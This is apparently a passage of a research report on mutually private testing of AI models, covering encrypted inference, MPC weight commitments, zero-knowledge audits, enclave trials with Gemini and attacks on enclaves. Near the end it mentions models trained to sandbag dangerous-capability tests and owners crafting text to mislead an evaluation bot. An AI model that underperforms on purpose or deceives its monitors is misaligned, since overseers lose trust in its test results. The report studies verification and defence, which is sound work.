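Faster hardware would help without changing the model. Intel presented Heracles, a chip for homomorphic encryption, at a conference in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip ran encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel Xeon, an ordinary server processor. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) says this range covers seven key operations, and traces the project to a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The chip supports CKKS, according to All About Industries' *Intel shows functional FHE accelerator for calculations on encrypted data*, which mentions no plans to sell it.

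These figures are for single operations, and Intel's demonstration checked an encrypted ballot rather than running a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip more a proof of concept than a useful accelerator.

The comparison with a Xeon also overstates the gain for an inspector, who would otherwise use graphics processors. Cachemir's estimated time per token is over four hours on an ordinary processor and 97 seconds on an A100, a ratio of about 150. If that ratio also applied to Intel's tests, Heracles would be roughly 7 to 37 times faster than an A100. This estimate is crude, but even a sevenfold speedup would cut the 97 seconds to about 14.

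An ordinary AI chip can be poorly suited to this work. In *AscendFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens with a Huawei Ascend 910B3. Their improvements cut the time from 77,471 seconds to 48,814 (13.6 hours), which was still about 500 times as long as the same researchers' TurboFHE needed on an H100.

The Ascend is built to multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers, while CKKS needs exact arithmetic on much larger integers. You et al. therefore have to split each 32-bit number into four bytes, multiply the pieces and recombine the results. The chip's theoretical peak for 32-bit additions is less than a fifth of the H100's, and its programming tools don't support multiplying two 32-bit numbers into a full 64-bit result.

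This doesn't explain the whole gap, because a bootstrap took only about ten times as long as on an H100, so better software for the rest of the run might help a lot. For now, two states with different chips could face very different run times for the same test, and the owner normally does the computing in a homomorphic inspection.

### Savings that need a different model

Other researchers redesign the model to suit the encryption. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2025) replaces softmax in a BERT model with Gaussian kernels, which score two tokens by how close their vectors are. This avoids softmax's division and its search for the largest score. The modified model performed about as well as the original.

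Zhu and colleagues remove attention altogether. They use Mamba-2, a state-space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. In simplified form, each token updates the summary h by the rule

new h = a × old h + s,

where a and s depend on the token. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

Applying the rule one token at a time would need a chain of 2,048 multiplications for 2,048 tokens, far more than a CKKS ciphertext allows without bootstrapping. Zhu and colleagues shorten the chain by combining updates before applying them. For example, multiplying by 2 and adding 1, then multiplying by 3 and adding 4, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 7. They combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so the length of the chain grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

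Their system, which also uses MPC, took 77.3 minutes to run a 12-layer model on 2,048 tokens with one A100, and 36 minutes with four A100s. It hides both the text and the weights from semi-honest parties, and accuracy on long documents stayed close to that of the unencrypted model. This is impressive for a text this long, but the model is small, and the researchers had to fine-tune it to work with their approximations.

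Such changes are common. Das and colleagues classify 14 of their 62 systems as modifying the model and another 40 as approximating it. Al Badawi and colleagues find that only 20% of the CKKS systems they surveyed both keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it. They also find that careful approximations preserve accuracy on models up to Llama-3-8B, so an inspector could reasonably insist on the original weights.

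Better packing, faster chips and SecMoE's method of selecting experts can leave those weights as they are. Replacing softmax or attention generally means retraining, which can change how a model behaves, including whether its safeguards work. A good score would then apply to the model customers use only if the owner gave them the modified copy. The owner could show that the two models give the same answers to public prompts, but the models might still answer the secret prompts differently.

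## What encryption leaves unprotected

MPC and homomorphic encryption leave three gaps. An answer can reveal part of the model that produced it, a malicious party can steal weights or falsify a score, and an owner can submit a different model for inspection from the one it sells.

### What ordinary answers reveal

Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same access as any paying customer to recover parts of commercial models from their ordinary outputs. At the time, the interfaces returned some token probabilities and let customers adjust them. For less than $20, they extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates. They also found the exact length of the activation vectors in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their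 interfaces in response.

Encryption would not have prevented the leak, although the last layer is a small part of GPT-3.5 Turbo and is not enough to run a copy of the model. An inspector who decrypts exact token probabilities gets the same kind of information as those customers did, even if circuit privacy hides everything else about the computation. Encryption could also help a dishonest inspector, because it prevents the owner from checking the prompts for suspicious patterns.

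An inspector might also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for appraising data, cites research in which successfully copying a model typically took around 10,000 queries. The 1,000-prompt test uses far fewer, but ten such tests would reach that number. *PrivaDE*'s own experiments use small image classifiers, so the figure is only a rough guide for language models.

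### Releasing less

The owner can limit these leaks by agreeing to a smaller result. The table gives the most information one run of the 1,000-prompt test could reveal for a model such as Llama-3-8B, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

| What the inspector receives | Upper limit | What the inspector cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, 200 tokens each | 3.4 million bits | Token probabilities |
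| Right or wrong for each prompt | 1,000 bits | The wording of the answers |
| Ten subject scores, 100 prompts each | 67 bits | Which prompts went wrong |
| One score | Under 10 bits | Which subjects went wrong |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | How close the model came to the bar |

Even 3.4 million bits is about 0.4 megabytes, while the weights of Llama-3-8B take up 16 gigabytes, so one test can't leak the whole model through its answers. The owner has more reason to worry about many tests, or about answers that are valuable or dangerous in themselves.

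A single score protects the owner well but is weak evidence. An inspector who sees only a score of 0.73 on 1,000 questions can't tell whether the 270 answers marked wrong were false, evasive, or correct but not recognised by the marking rule. Separate scores for ten subjects would show where the model is weak and still reveal very little about its weights, so they seem a better choice for most tests.

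Arc, the MPC auditing system by Lycklama and colleagues, offers a similar choice to someone who wants to know which training data influenced a prediction. One type of audit identifies individual training examples, while another reports only how much each contributor's data mattered, which reveals less about the data.

Limiting the number of prompts makes the evidence less precise. A score of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 8.7 points with 100. A short test is also likely to miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing the failure, compared with 37% for a test of 1,000.

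The parties could also add random noise to the score inside the protocol. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points would widen the margin of error for 1,000 prompts from 2.8 to 4.8 points. The inspector could remove most of the noise by averaging 100 runs of the test, so the owner would still have to limit the number of runs.

The protocol can send the score only to the inspector, which makes it harder for the owner to learn about the tests from scores. If the inspector later publishes the score, the owner will see it, but will have only one result to study if it had to commit to a single model beforehand.

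Running the test can also give the owner clues. Das and colleagues list token counts, batch sizes and communication volume among the details that can stay visible when the inputs and weights are encrypted. An owner who sees that the model stopped after 15 tokens might guess that it refused to answer. The machines can hide the answer's length by always generating the same number of tokens, but then short answers take as much computation as long ones.

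### When the server works with the inspector

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) studies a homomorphic encryption arrangement that includes a hired server. The owner encrypts its weights with one key, the inspector encrypts its prompt with another, and the server runs the encrypted model on the encrypted prompt. Decrypting the result requires both keys, so neither the server nor the inspector alone can read the weights.

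If the server and the inspector collude, they can steal the weights without the owner noticing. The owner has to help decrypt a result that it isn't allowed to read, so it can't check what the inspector will receive. Sperling and Kulkarni conclude that the theft always succeeds and that the colluding parties can repeat it until they have the whole model.

An owner that runs the model on its own machines doesn't face this danger, which is another reason to prefer that arrangement. It would matter if two states hired a neutral company to do the computing. An inspector that ran the encrypted model itself wouldn't need to collude with anyone.

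The proposed defence uses some of the ciphertext's slots to hide a test of the server inside each computation.

1. The inspector leaves some slots of its encrypted input empty. The owner fills them with random numbers, shuffles all the slots in a secret order, and arranges its encrypted weights to match.
2. The server runs the model on the inspector's slots and a random function of the same form on the owner's slots. It can't tell which slots are which.
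3. The owner multiplies every slot of the result by a secret random number and helps the inspector decrypt these masked values. The inspector sends back a hash (a short fingerprint) of the values in the check slots.
4. The owner knows what those values should be, so it can compute the correct hash. If the two hashes match, the owner reveals the random numbers, and the inspector can remove the mask from its own result.

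If d slots hold results and m hold checks, the chance of stealing k weights undetected is at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ,

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. With just two check slots out of 1,024, someone who stole one weight per run would escape detection each time with a probability of 99.8%. But the chance of taking all the weights of a model with 32,768 of them would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. On average, the owner would detect the theft after about 512 runs, when the thief had only a few hundred weights.

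This is good protection against the theft of a whole model, and two check slots use only 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity. However, the method doesn't yet work for models whose matrix products rotate the ciphertexts, as the homomorphic systems for Llama-3-8B do, because the secret shuffle disrupts the rotations. Sperling and Kulkarni leave this problem to future work. They evaluate the method with calculated probabilities rather than timed runs.

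The check also can't show whether the server or the inspector cheated, so a dishonest inspector might get an honest server blamed. A dishonest owner could also exploit the hash by asking for a hash of the inspector's result instead of the check values. If the result had only a few possible values, the owner could learn it by hashing each one and looking for a match.

### What malicious security costs

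Few MPC systems for language models offer malicious security, and two from 2025 show the usual compromises. *Mosformer* runs transformers among three parties, no two of which may collude. *SHARK* needs only two parties, but relies on random numbers prepared beforehand, as Sigma does.

PrivaDE shows in more detail what two parties who distrust each other have to accept. It lets a model's owner and a data seller compute how useful the seller's data would be, and it protects each from a malicious partner. Wong and colleagues first trained smaller models to imitate the originals, then ran PrivaDE on 50 representative pictures from each of three 1,000-picture datasets.

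| Pictures | Weights, original | Weights, smaller copy | Online time | Total time | Data exchanged for the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 61,706 | 3,968 | 45 s | 13 min | 402 GB |
| Objects, 10 types | 272,474 | 83,126 | 66 s | 13 min | 347 GB |
| Objects, 100 types | 4,506,276 | 1,727,588 | 873 s | 56 min | 1,355 GB |

PrivaDE's two parties exchanged about 8 gigabytes per picture of a digit to run the first few layers of a model with fewer than 4,000 weights. Rajore and colleagues' semi-honest system exchanged about 39 gigabytes per passage for Llama-2-7B, which has over a million times as many weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PrivaDE's total is mostly preprocessing, which the other figure probably leaves out. Both of PrivaDE's parties also ran on one computer, so its running times don't include real network delays.

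PrivaDE would be even slower without three shortcuts, none of which suits an inspection very well. The first is to test a smaller copy of the model. The copy was 27% accurate on the ten types of object, compared with 37% for the original, and the two models' scores for different datasets had a rank correlation of 0.85. That may be good enough for pricing data, but an inspector needs to know how the original model behaves.

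It also runs only the first block of layers under MPC. The data seller receives the weights of the middle block and runs it in plaintext, and the model's owner runs the last block on the resulting activations. In an inspection, this would give away part of the owner's model.

PrivaDE uses zero-knowledge proofs to check the middle and last blocks, but proves only a random sample of the work. In one example, the parties run a ten-layer model on 100 inputs, and someone falsifies ten results. Proving six random layers for each of 25 random inputs covers 15% of the work and has a better than 80% chance of detecting the cheating.

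Spot checks work well when one false result barely changes the score. In the 1,000-prompt test, an owner would have to falsify ten answers to raise its score from 0.73 to 0.74, and checking a random 15% of answers would detect the cheating about 80% of the time. An owner who falsified a single answer to hide a dangerous one would escape detection 85% of the time. If rare failures mattered, the inspector would therefore need a proof for every answer.

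PrivaDE has a useful way to deal with a party that sees the result and quits before the other side receives it. Both parties pay a deposit beforehand, and a party that fails to deliver its final message on time loses its deposit. This could work between companies, but a state that had just learned something important about a rival's model might be happy to lose the money.

### Tying the test to one set of weights

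Malicious security doesn't stop an owner from substituting a safer model, so the protocol also needs to check that the weights match a commitment the owner published before the test.

An inspector can check the weights by hashing them inside the MPC protocol and comparing the result with a published hash, but hashes consist mostly of non-linear operations, which MPC computes slowly. Arc replaces the hash with a polynomial whose coefficients are the weights, so the check takes mostly additions and multiplications by public numbers.

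Suppose a model has two weights, 7 and 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The owner publishes a commitment to the polynomial g(z) = 7z + 3z².

1. At the start of the test, the owner enters 7 and 3 as secret shares, along with a random mask, say 50. It also publishes a commitment to the mask.
2. The parties jointly choose a random value for z, say 2.
3. The machines use their shares to compute g(2) + 50 = 14 + 12 + 50 = 76, and reveal the total.
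4. The owner proves that the committed polynomial and mask really do add up to 76 when z is 2.

If the owner had entered 7 and 4 instead, the machines would have revealed 80, and the owner couldn't have produced a valid proof. The mask keeps the revealed number from giving away anything about the weights.

A dishonest owner could pass with the wrong weights by chance, because two different polynomials can have the same value at some points. But different polynomials built from d weights can agree at no more than d points, so the chance of passing is at most d divided by the modulus. Arc's modulus has 76 digits, so the chance is negligible even for a model with billions of weights.

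Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc on four models, from a logistic regression with about 3,000 weights to a BERT with 85 million. Arc's checks and commitments added between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction. Over a simulated long-distance connection, hashing took more than 30 hours for one prediction by a model with 3.9 million weights. Pedersen commitments, an older method that commits to each weight separately, needed 11 gigabytes of storage for BERT, while Arc's receipt for a prediction is 720 bytes.

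These checks still took at least ten times as long as the predictions themselves. Converting the shares took 35% to 66% of the extra time, because fast MPC for neural networks and the commitment scheme use different moduli. But Lycklama and colleagues note that the servers can check the weights once and keep the shares for later predictions. An inspector could then use one check of the weights for all 1,000 prompts.

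If checking time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with eight billion weights would take several hours to check, which is acceptable for a test that already takes hours or days. The estimate is rough because it extends the results to a model nearly 100 times larger. The experiments also used three parties, most of them honest, and two parties would need slower protocols.

### Proofs instead of MPC

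An owner can also run a test on its own machines and prove afterwards that it used the committed weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built ZKAudit to work this way (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). They chose proofs partly because MPC needs a lot of communication to withstand malicious parties. They estimate that training an eight-layer image classifier under such a protocol could take 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in cloud data charges.

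In ZKAudit, the model's owner first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Later, someone proposes an audit, which can be any computation on the data and weights. If the owner agrees, it publishes the result with a proof that it did the computation correctly.

The proofs are ZK-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that don't require the parties to exchange messages back and forth. Proving one training step on one picture took the owner between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The proof was about 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check. Anyone can check it, so several regulators could use the same proof.

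Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried ZKAudit on a small film recommender and on image classifiers from the MobileNet family, which have at most a few million weights. They calculated the costs from cloud computing prices.

| Audit | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recommender suppressing an item? (within 5 percentage points) | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
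| Do the training pictures include copies of a protected one? | Flower classifier | $108 |
| How would different training inputs or settings change the recommendations? | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

The audit for copied pictures could in principle help with leaked tests by proving to an inspector that the training data didn't contain its prompts. The audit cost about 10 cents for each of the 1,020 training pictures. At that price, checking ten billion documents would cost a billion dollars, and proving that a language model was trained on those documents would add much more. The inspector would also have to reveal its prompts.

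Waiwitlikhit and colleagues left language models to future work, but other researchers have since produced proofs for single runs of them. *zkLLM* (2024) reports a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (2025) reports one for GPT-2, a far smaller model, in less than 25 seconds. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 prompts would take about ten days on one system, or a few hours on 100 systems.

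These proofs hide the weights from the inspector but not the prompts from the owner, who needs to see them to run the model and make the proof efficiently. ZKAudit has the same limitation, and it also reveals the architecture. Such proofs would suit tests that the inspector doesn't need to reuse. The owner could commit to its weights before seeing the prompts, which would stop it from choosing a model to fit them.

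Combining such a proof with homomorphic encryption would be much harder. The owner would have to prove that it ran the encrypted computation correctly, and a single encrypted pass already takes more than 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one. Checking a commitment inside MPC with malicious security looks more realistic, because the protocol itself ensures that the rest of the computation is correct.

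### Whether customers use the tested model

Neither ZKAudit's proofs nor Arc's checks can show that the committed weights are the ones in general use. Arc's receipts would let customers check that their answers came from the tested model, but the owner would have to produce every answer under MPC or with a proof, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

Checking a random sample of answers would take less computation than checking them all. The inspector could buy answers as an ordinary customer, have the owner's servers sign each one, and later ask for proofs that some of them came from the committed weights. If 5% of answers came from a different model, 100 random checks would catch the owner more than 99% of the time. This works only if the owner can't recognise the inspector's account. The proof also uses slightly different arithmetic from the live service, so even an honest owner's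 answers might sometimes fail to match.

The answers customers get also depend on more than the weights. The owner may add hidden instructions, filter the answers, or send some questions to a different model. The commitment could cover the instructions and filters too, but the owner would need a new commitment whenever it changed them.

Random checks of this kind can't cover models that the owner uses only internally, because the inspector can't buy answers from them. Finding those models would still require the inspectors and intelligence gathering that the treaty proposals rely on.

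### Shuffled and split activations

Some systems avoid most of the computation that encryption requires by leaving the activations unencrypted. One method shuffles their entries into a secret order, and the server computes on the shuffled numbers in plaintext. Another splits the model between the parties, who exchange ordinary activations where the two parts meet. Both are much faster than MPC or homomorphic encryption because the machines do almost the same arithmetic as usual.

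Researchers have broken schemes of both kinds. Das and colleagues call the attacks severe. They cite one that recovered weights despite shuffling, which in an inspection would expose the owner's model. They also cite one that reconstructed inputs from split activations, which would expose the inspector's prompts.

PrivaDE uses both ideas by splitting the model and mixing the first block's output in a secret way. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that MPC and zero-knowledge proofs don't protect any parts that are revealed. They measure the danger by training a network to reconstruct the seller's pictures from the activations, and accept a split if the reconstructions score below 0.3 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A score below the threshold shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed on the same activations. The parties also have no equivalent threshold for text, where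 recovering a few words of a secret prompt could spoil it.

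## Live trials with protected hardware

In all known cases where one organisation tested another's language model under mutual privacy, the test ran in an enclave, largely because a model runs almost as fast there as on an unprotected machine. An enclave can also run the owner's ordinary software, so nobody has to replace softmax with a polynomial or convert the weights to whole numbers, but the inspector and the owner both have to trust the chip.

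### How an enclave runs a test

An enclave for a language model usually spans two chips, a main processor and a graphics processor such as the H100, which has its own protected mode. According to Trask and colleagues, the main processor creates a new memory encryption key whenever the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

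Protected hardware keeps secrets from whoever operates the machine, but the software inside could still send the inspector's prompts to the owner. Both sides therefore need to know exactly what is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The processor signs the list of hashes, called a measurement, which changes if any layer changes.

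The inspector can work out what the measurement should be by rebuilding the software from its public source code. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. The inspector could also have an auditor rebuild it. If several people rebuild the software, one honest person is enough to discover that the host has substituted different software.

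A test then goes as follows:

1. Either side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The side that does this can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The inspector and the owner each send the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement and a new public key. The random number prevents the host from sending an old report.
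3. Each side checks the chip maker's signature and the measurement, then uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.
4. The owner uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The inspector uploads its prompts and any marking code.
5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from any permitted redactions, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the result to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

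The two sides can prepare for this with mock versions of the model and the test, which have the same format as the real ones but contain nothing secret.

They can't check the lowest layers of software, which come from Intel or AMD, because those companies don't publish the source code. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same code, so a host can't alter it to target one victim. This is reassuring if the host is dishonest, but less so if the chip maker is helping it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, says users have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe, distributes genuine certificates and has no exploitable flaw in its security firmware.

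### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and the five rows for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

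The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest, about 27 minutes, writing the evaluation together and approving it.

The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation, and they could, at least with public material. Negotiations over real weights and tests would probably take much longer, because lawyers and security staff would have more to object to. The participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something simpler, like the padlock browsers show for a secure website.

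The trial is weaker evidence about secrecy, because the researcher could see the model's whole architecture and nobody had a reason to attack the system. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* nevertheless presents it as a successful trial of safety evaluations of frontier models, with Anthropic's weights and the institute's data kept private. It doesn't mention the stand-ins. OpenMined's 2026 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial used public assets and did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

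### Secret prompts for a secret Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first trials with real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to a student seeing an exam in advance. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI verification and evaluation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not publish.

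AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. Google streamed the weights into the enclave and ran the model with its usual serving software. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff mark them.

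| | AVERI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Could read them | Could not |
| Model's answers | Could read them | Could not |
| Weights | Could not read them | Could read them |
| Code that runs the model | Could inspect only part | Could read it |

AVERI therefore received the full answers, although the enclave could have released only a score. This was sensible for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, because anyone who pays for the model can already collect its answers. An owner testing an unreleased model might want the answers scored inside the enclave too.

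Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts they ran, how the model scored or how long the test took. They put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 post on Nvidia's blog. The estimate is plausible, since Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% on Llama-2-7B.

This was a major advance on the 2024 trial because a leading company put the weights of a proprietary model into a shared computation, and two outside organisations trusted it with prompts they wanted to reuse. One was a government body testing a foreign company's model on that company's own machines.

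Medicine has a similar system. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, now runs in Google's enclaves, letting developers test models on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code. The launch came three weeks before the Gemini announcement, so Google's claim to a world first applies to frontier-class models rather than to mutually private testing in general.

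### How much depended on Google

An enclave is safe only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In the Gemini trials, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so AVERI was using a Google machine to hide its prompts from Google.

Trask and colleagues describe three further weaknesses:

- Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it called only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
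- Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside can reproduce it exactly.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

AVERI thus relied on Google for the machine, part of the code and the confirmation that everything was in order. Isaac and colleagues describe the prompts as confined to a "cryptographic 'box'", but it might not have stopped Google from deliberately reading them. It probably did keep the prompts from ending up in a log and later in a training set, which was the more likely problem. To read them deliberately, Google would have had to deceive its partners, and many employees could have noticed.

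A second test could reduce this dependence if the inspector rented the enclave from a different cloud provider and had an independent service check the report. Google would then have to trust the other provider's machine with its weights, which may be harder to arrange than the trust required of the inspector.

Staff from OpenMined and Google, which both had an interest in the results, wrote the paper with colleagues from AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the test, and Google sells the enclave service and owns the model. Such involvement is normal for a first trial, but no independent team has yet published an attempt to break the system.

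The trials also leave open how to test the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections between the processors. The 2024 team warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model.

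### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers broke the protection of several widely used enclaves in 2025 and 2026. Many of their attacks need a few minutes of physical access to the machine. The attacker puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and can then watch or disturb the encrypted data passing through.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the way current server processors encrypt memory. While the key is unchanged, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext, and an attacker can exploit the repetition. Fixing this requires a change to the processor itself.

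Battering RAM works on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the machine's operating system. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks the H100-style protection of graphics processors, because Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's enclave to establish trust.

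In September 2026, a month after the Gemini announcement, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described an attack in *DDRop*. They used an interposer to block some writes to memory, so the processor kept reading old data. The encryption doesn't expose this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, which protected the main processor's memory in AVERI's test, they could take control of a protected machine and forge its signed reports. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. The interposer costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

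Forged reports are especially serious because an owner who could sign them could run ordinary software that records every prompt and still show the inspector the expected measurement. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies an Intel machine's reports, so an owner could attack another genuine machine to make the test machine look trustworthy.

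Other attacks don't require touching the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which a malicious host interferes with an AMD processor as it starts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and let the host read and change protected memory and forge reports. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip using only software.

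The connection to the enclave can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could show a client a genuine enclave's report while diverting the client's data to another machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Trask and colleagues try to tie the two together by putting the enclave's public key in the report, but it isn't clear whether their method would prevent the attack.

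### What the chip makers fix

Intel and AMD treat software attacks and physical attacks differently. AMD acknowledged Fabricked and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. Both companies published advisories about TEE.fail, but said their products aren't meant to withstand attacks that require physical access. They said the same about DDRop, for which a simple software patch isn't feasible.

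AMD's current firmware does slightly more than this policy suggests. It checks for one kind of memory manipulation when the machine starts and includes the result in the signed report. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that a cheap interposer has already bypassed a check of this type, because the check runs only at startup.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the usual customer, who rents a machine from a cloud provider and worries about hackers or careless administrators. *TEE Anchor* points out that a tightly guarded data centre offers better protection against interposers. In an inspection, though, the guards may work for the side that wants to cheat, and an owner that hosts the enclave has unlimited time alone with the machine.

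Whose secrets are at greater risk therefore depends on who hosts the enclave. A successful attack exposes the prompts if the owner is the host, and the weights if the inspector is. It is usually better for the owner to host, because writing new prompts costs the inspector less than training a new model would cost the owner. The inspector could also ask to examine the machine beforehand and to keep someone beside it during the test.

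### Between rival states

Rival states would have to worry about the chip maker as well as the host. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. A Chinese inspector using their chips would have to trust that none of them had given the US government a signing key, and an American inspector would have to trust the maker of a Chinese chip in the same way. If the host and the chip maker answer to the same government, the assumption that they won't collude is weak.

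Scher and Thiergart already had doubts in 2024, before any of these attacks. They noted that Nvidia had not designed the H100's protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in them. They estimated that it would take one to four years to develop enclaves that could prove a tested model was the same one that had been trained and deployed.

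Such a proof would be an advantage over MPC. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could require every deployed model to run in an enclave, which would sign a hash of the model's weights. Inspectors could then compare this hash with the one from the test. Enclaves slow a model so little that an owner could run its whole commercial service this way. But inspectors could trust the proof only as far as they trust the chip's signature.

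Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about using enclaves for deeper tests, in which the inspector retrains the model or studies its internals and uses the results to decide what to do next. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which code the inspector may run and what the inspector may learn. They think it might be simpler to send inspectors to a data centre that both states trust.

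They also suggest that an AI system could do the inspecting. The states would jointly build an "evaluations bot" that experiments on the model with full access to its weights and reports only its conclusion. An enclave is fast enough to run the bot beside the model it is testing. If both sides have a copy of the bot, however, the model's owner can practise on its copy to find text that reliably misleads the bot. Keeping the bot secret from both sides would prevent this, but then neither could check what it had been built to do.

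Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the security features in AI chips. They think the features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but see "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. States may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances, a determined state could get around both the chips' own features and external monitoring devices.

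The research they propose includes a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches a published design. This would let a state use a rival's chips without relying on the manufacturer's account of what they contain. They also call for open designs that many experts have examined, trial programmes, and teams paid to attack the results. The Gemini tests are a first step towards such trial programmes, but they involved cooperative organisations.

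### A sealed box around the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called a flexHEG, designed to withstand attacks by states. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, all its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

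An interposer attack on such a device would be much harder, because the connection between processor and memory would be inside the enclosure. The design would be open source, and the states involved would monitor the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues suggest mutually private evaluation as one use. The guarantee processor could confirm that a model scored below some limit on a test without revealing the model or its answers. It could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved devices.

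This is the most convincing hardware proposal for rival states because it treats physical access as a central problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The enclosure would then have to survive attacks by intelligence agencies with large budgets, many devices to practise on and a strong motive.

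Better protective hardware also wouldn't make the test more informative. Petrie and colleagues warn that an owner could train a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and that this training is very difficult to detect without reading private data.

### Keeping a few secrets out of the enclave

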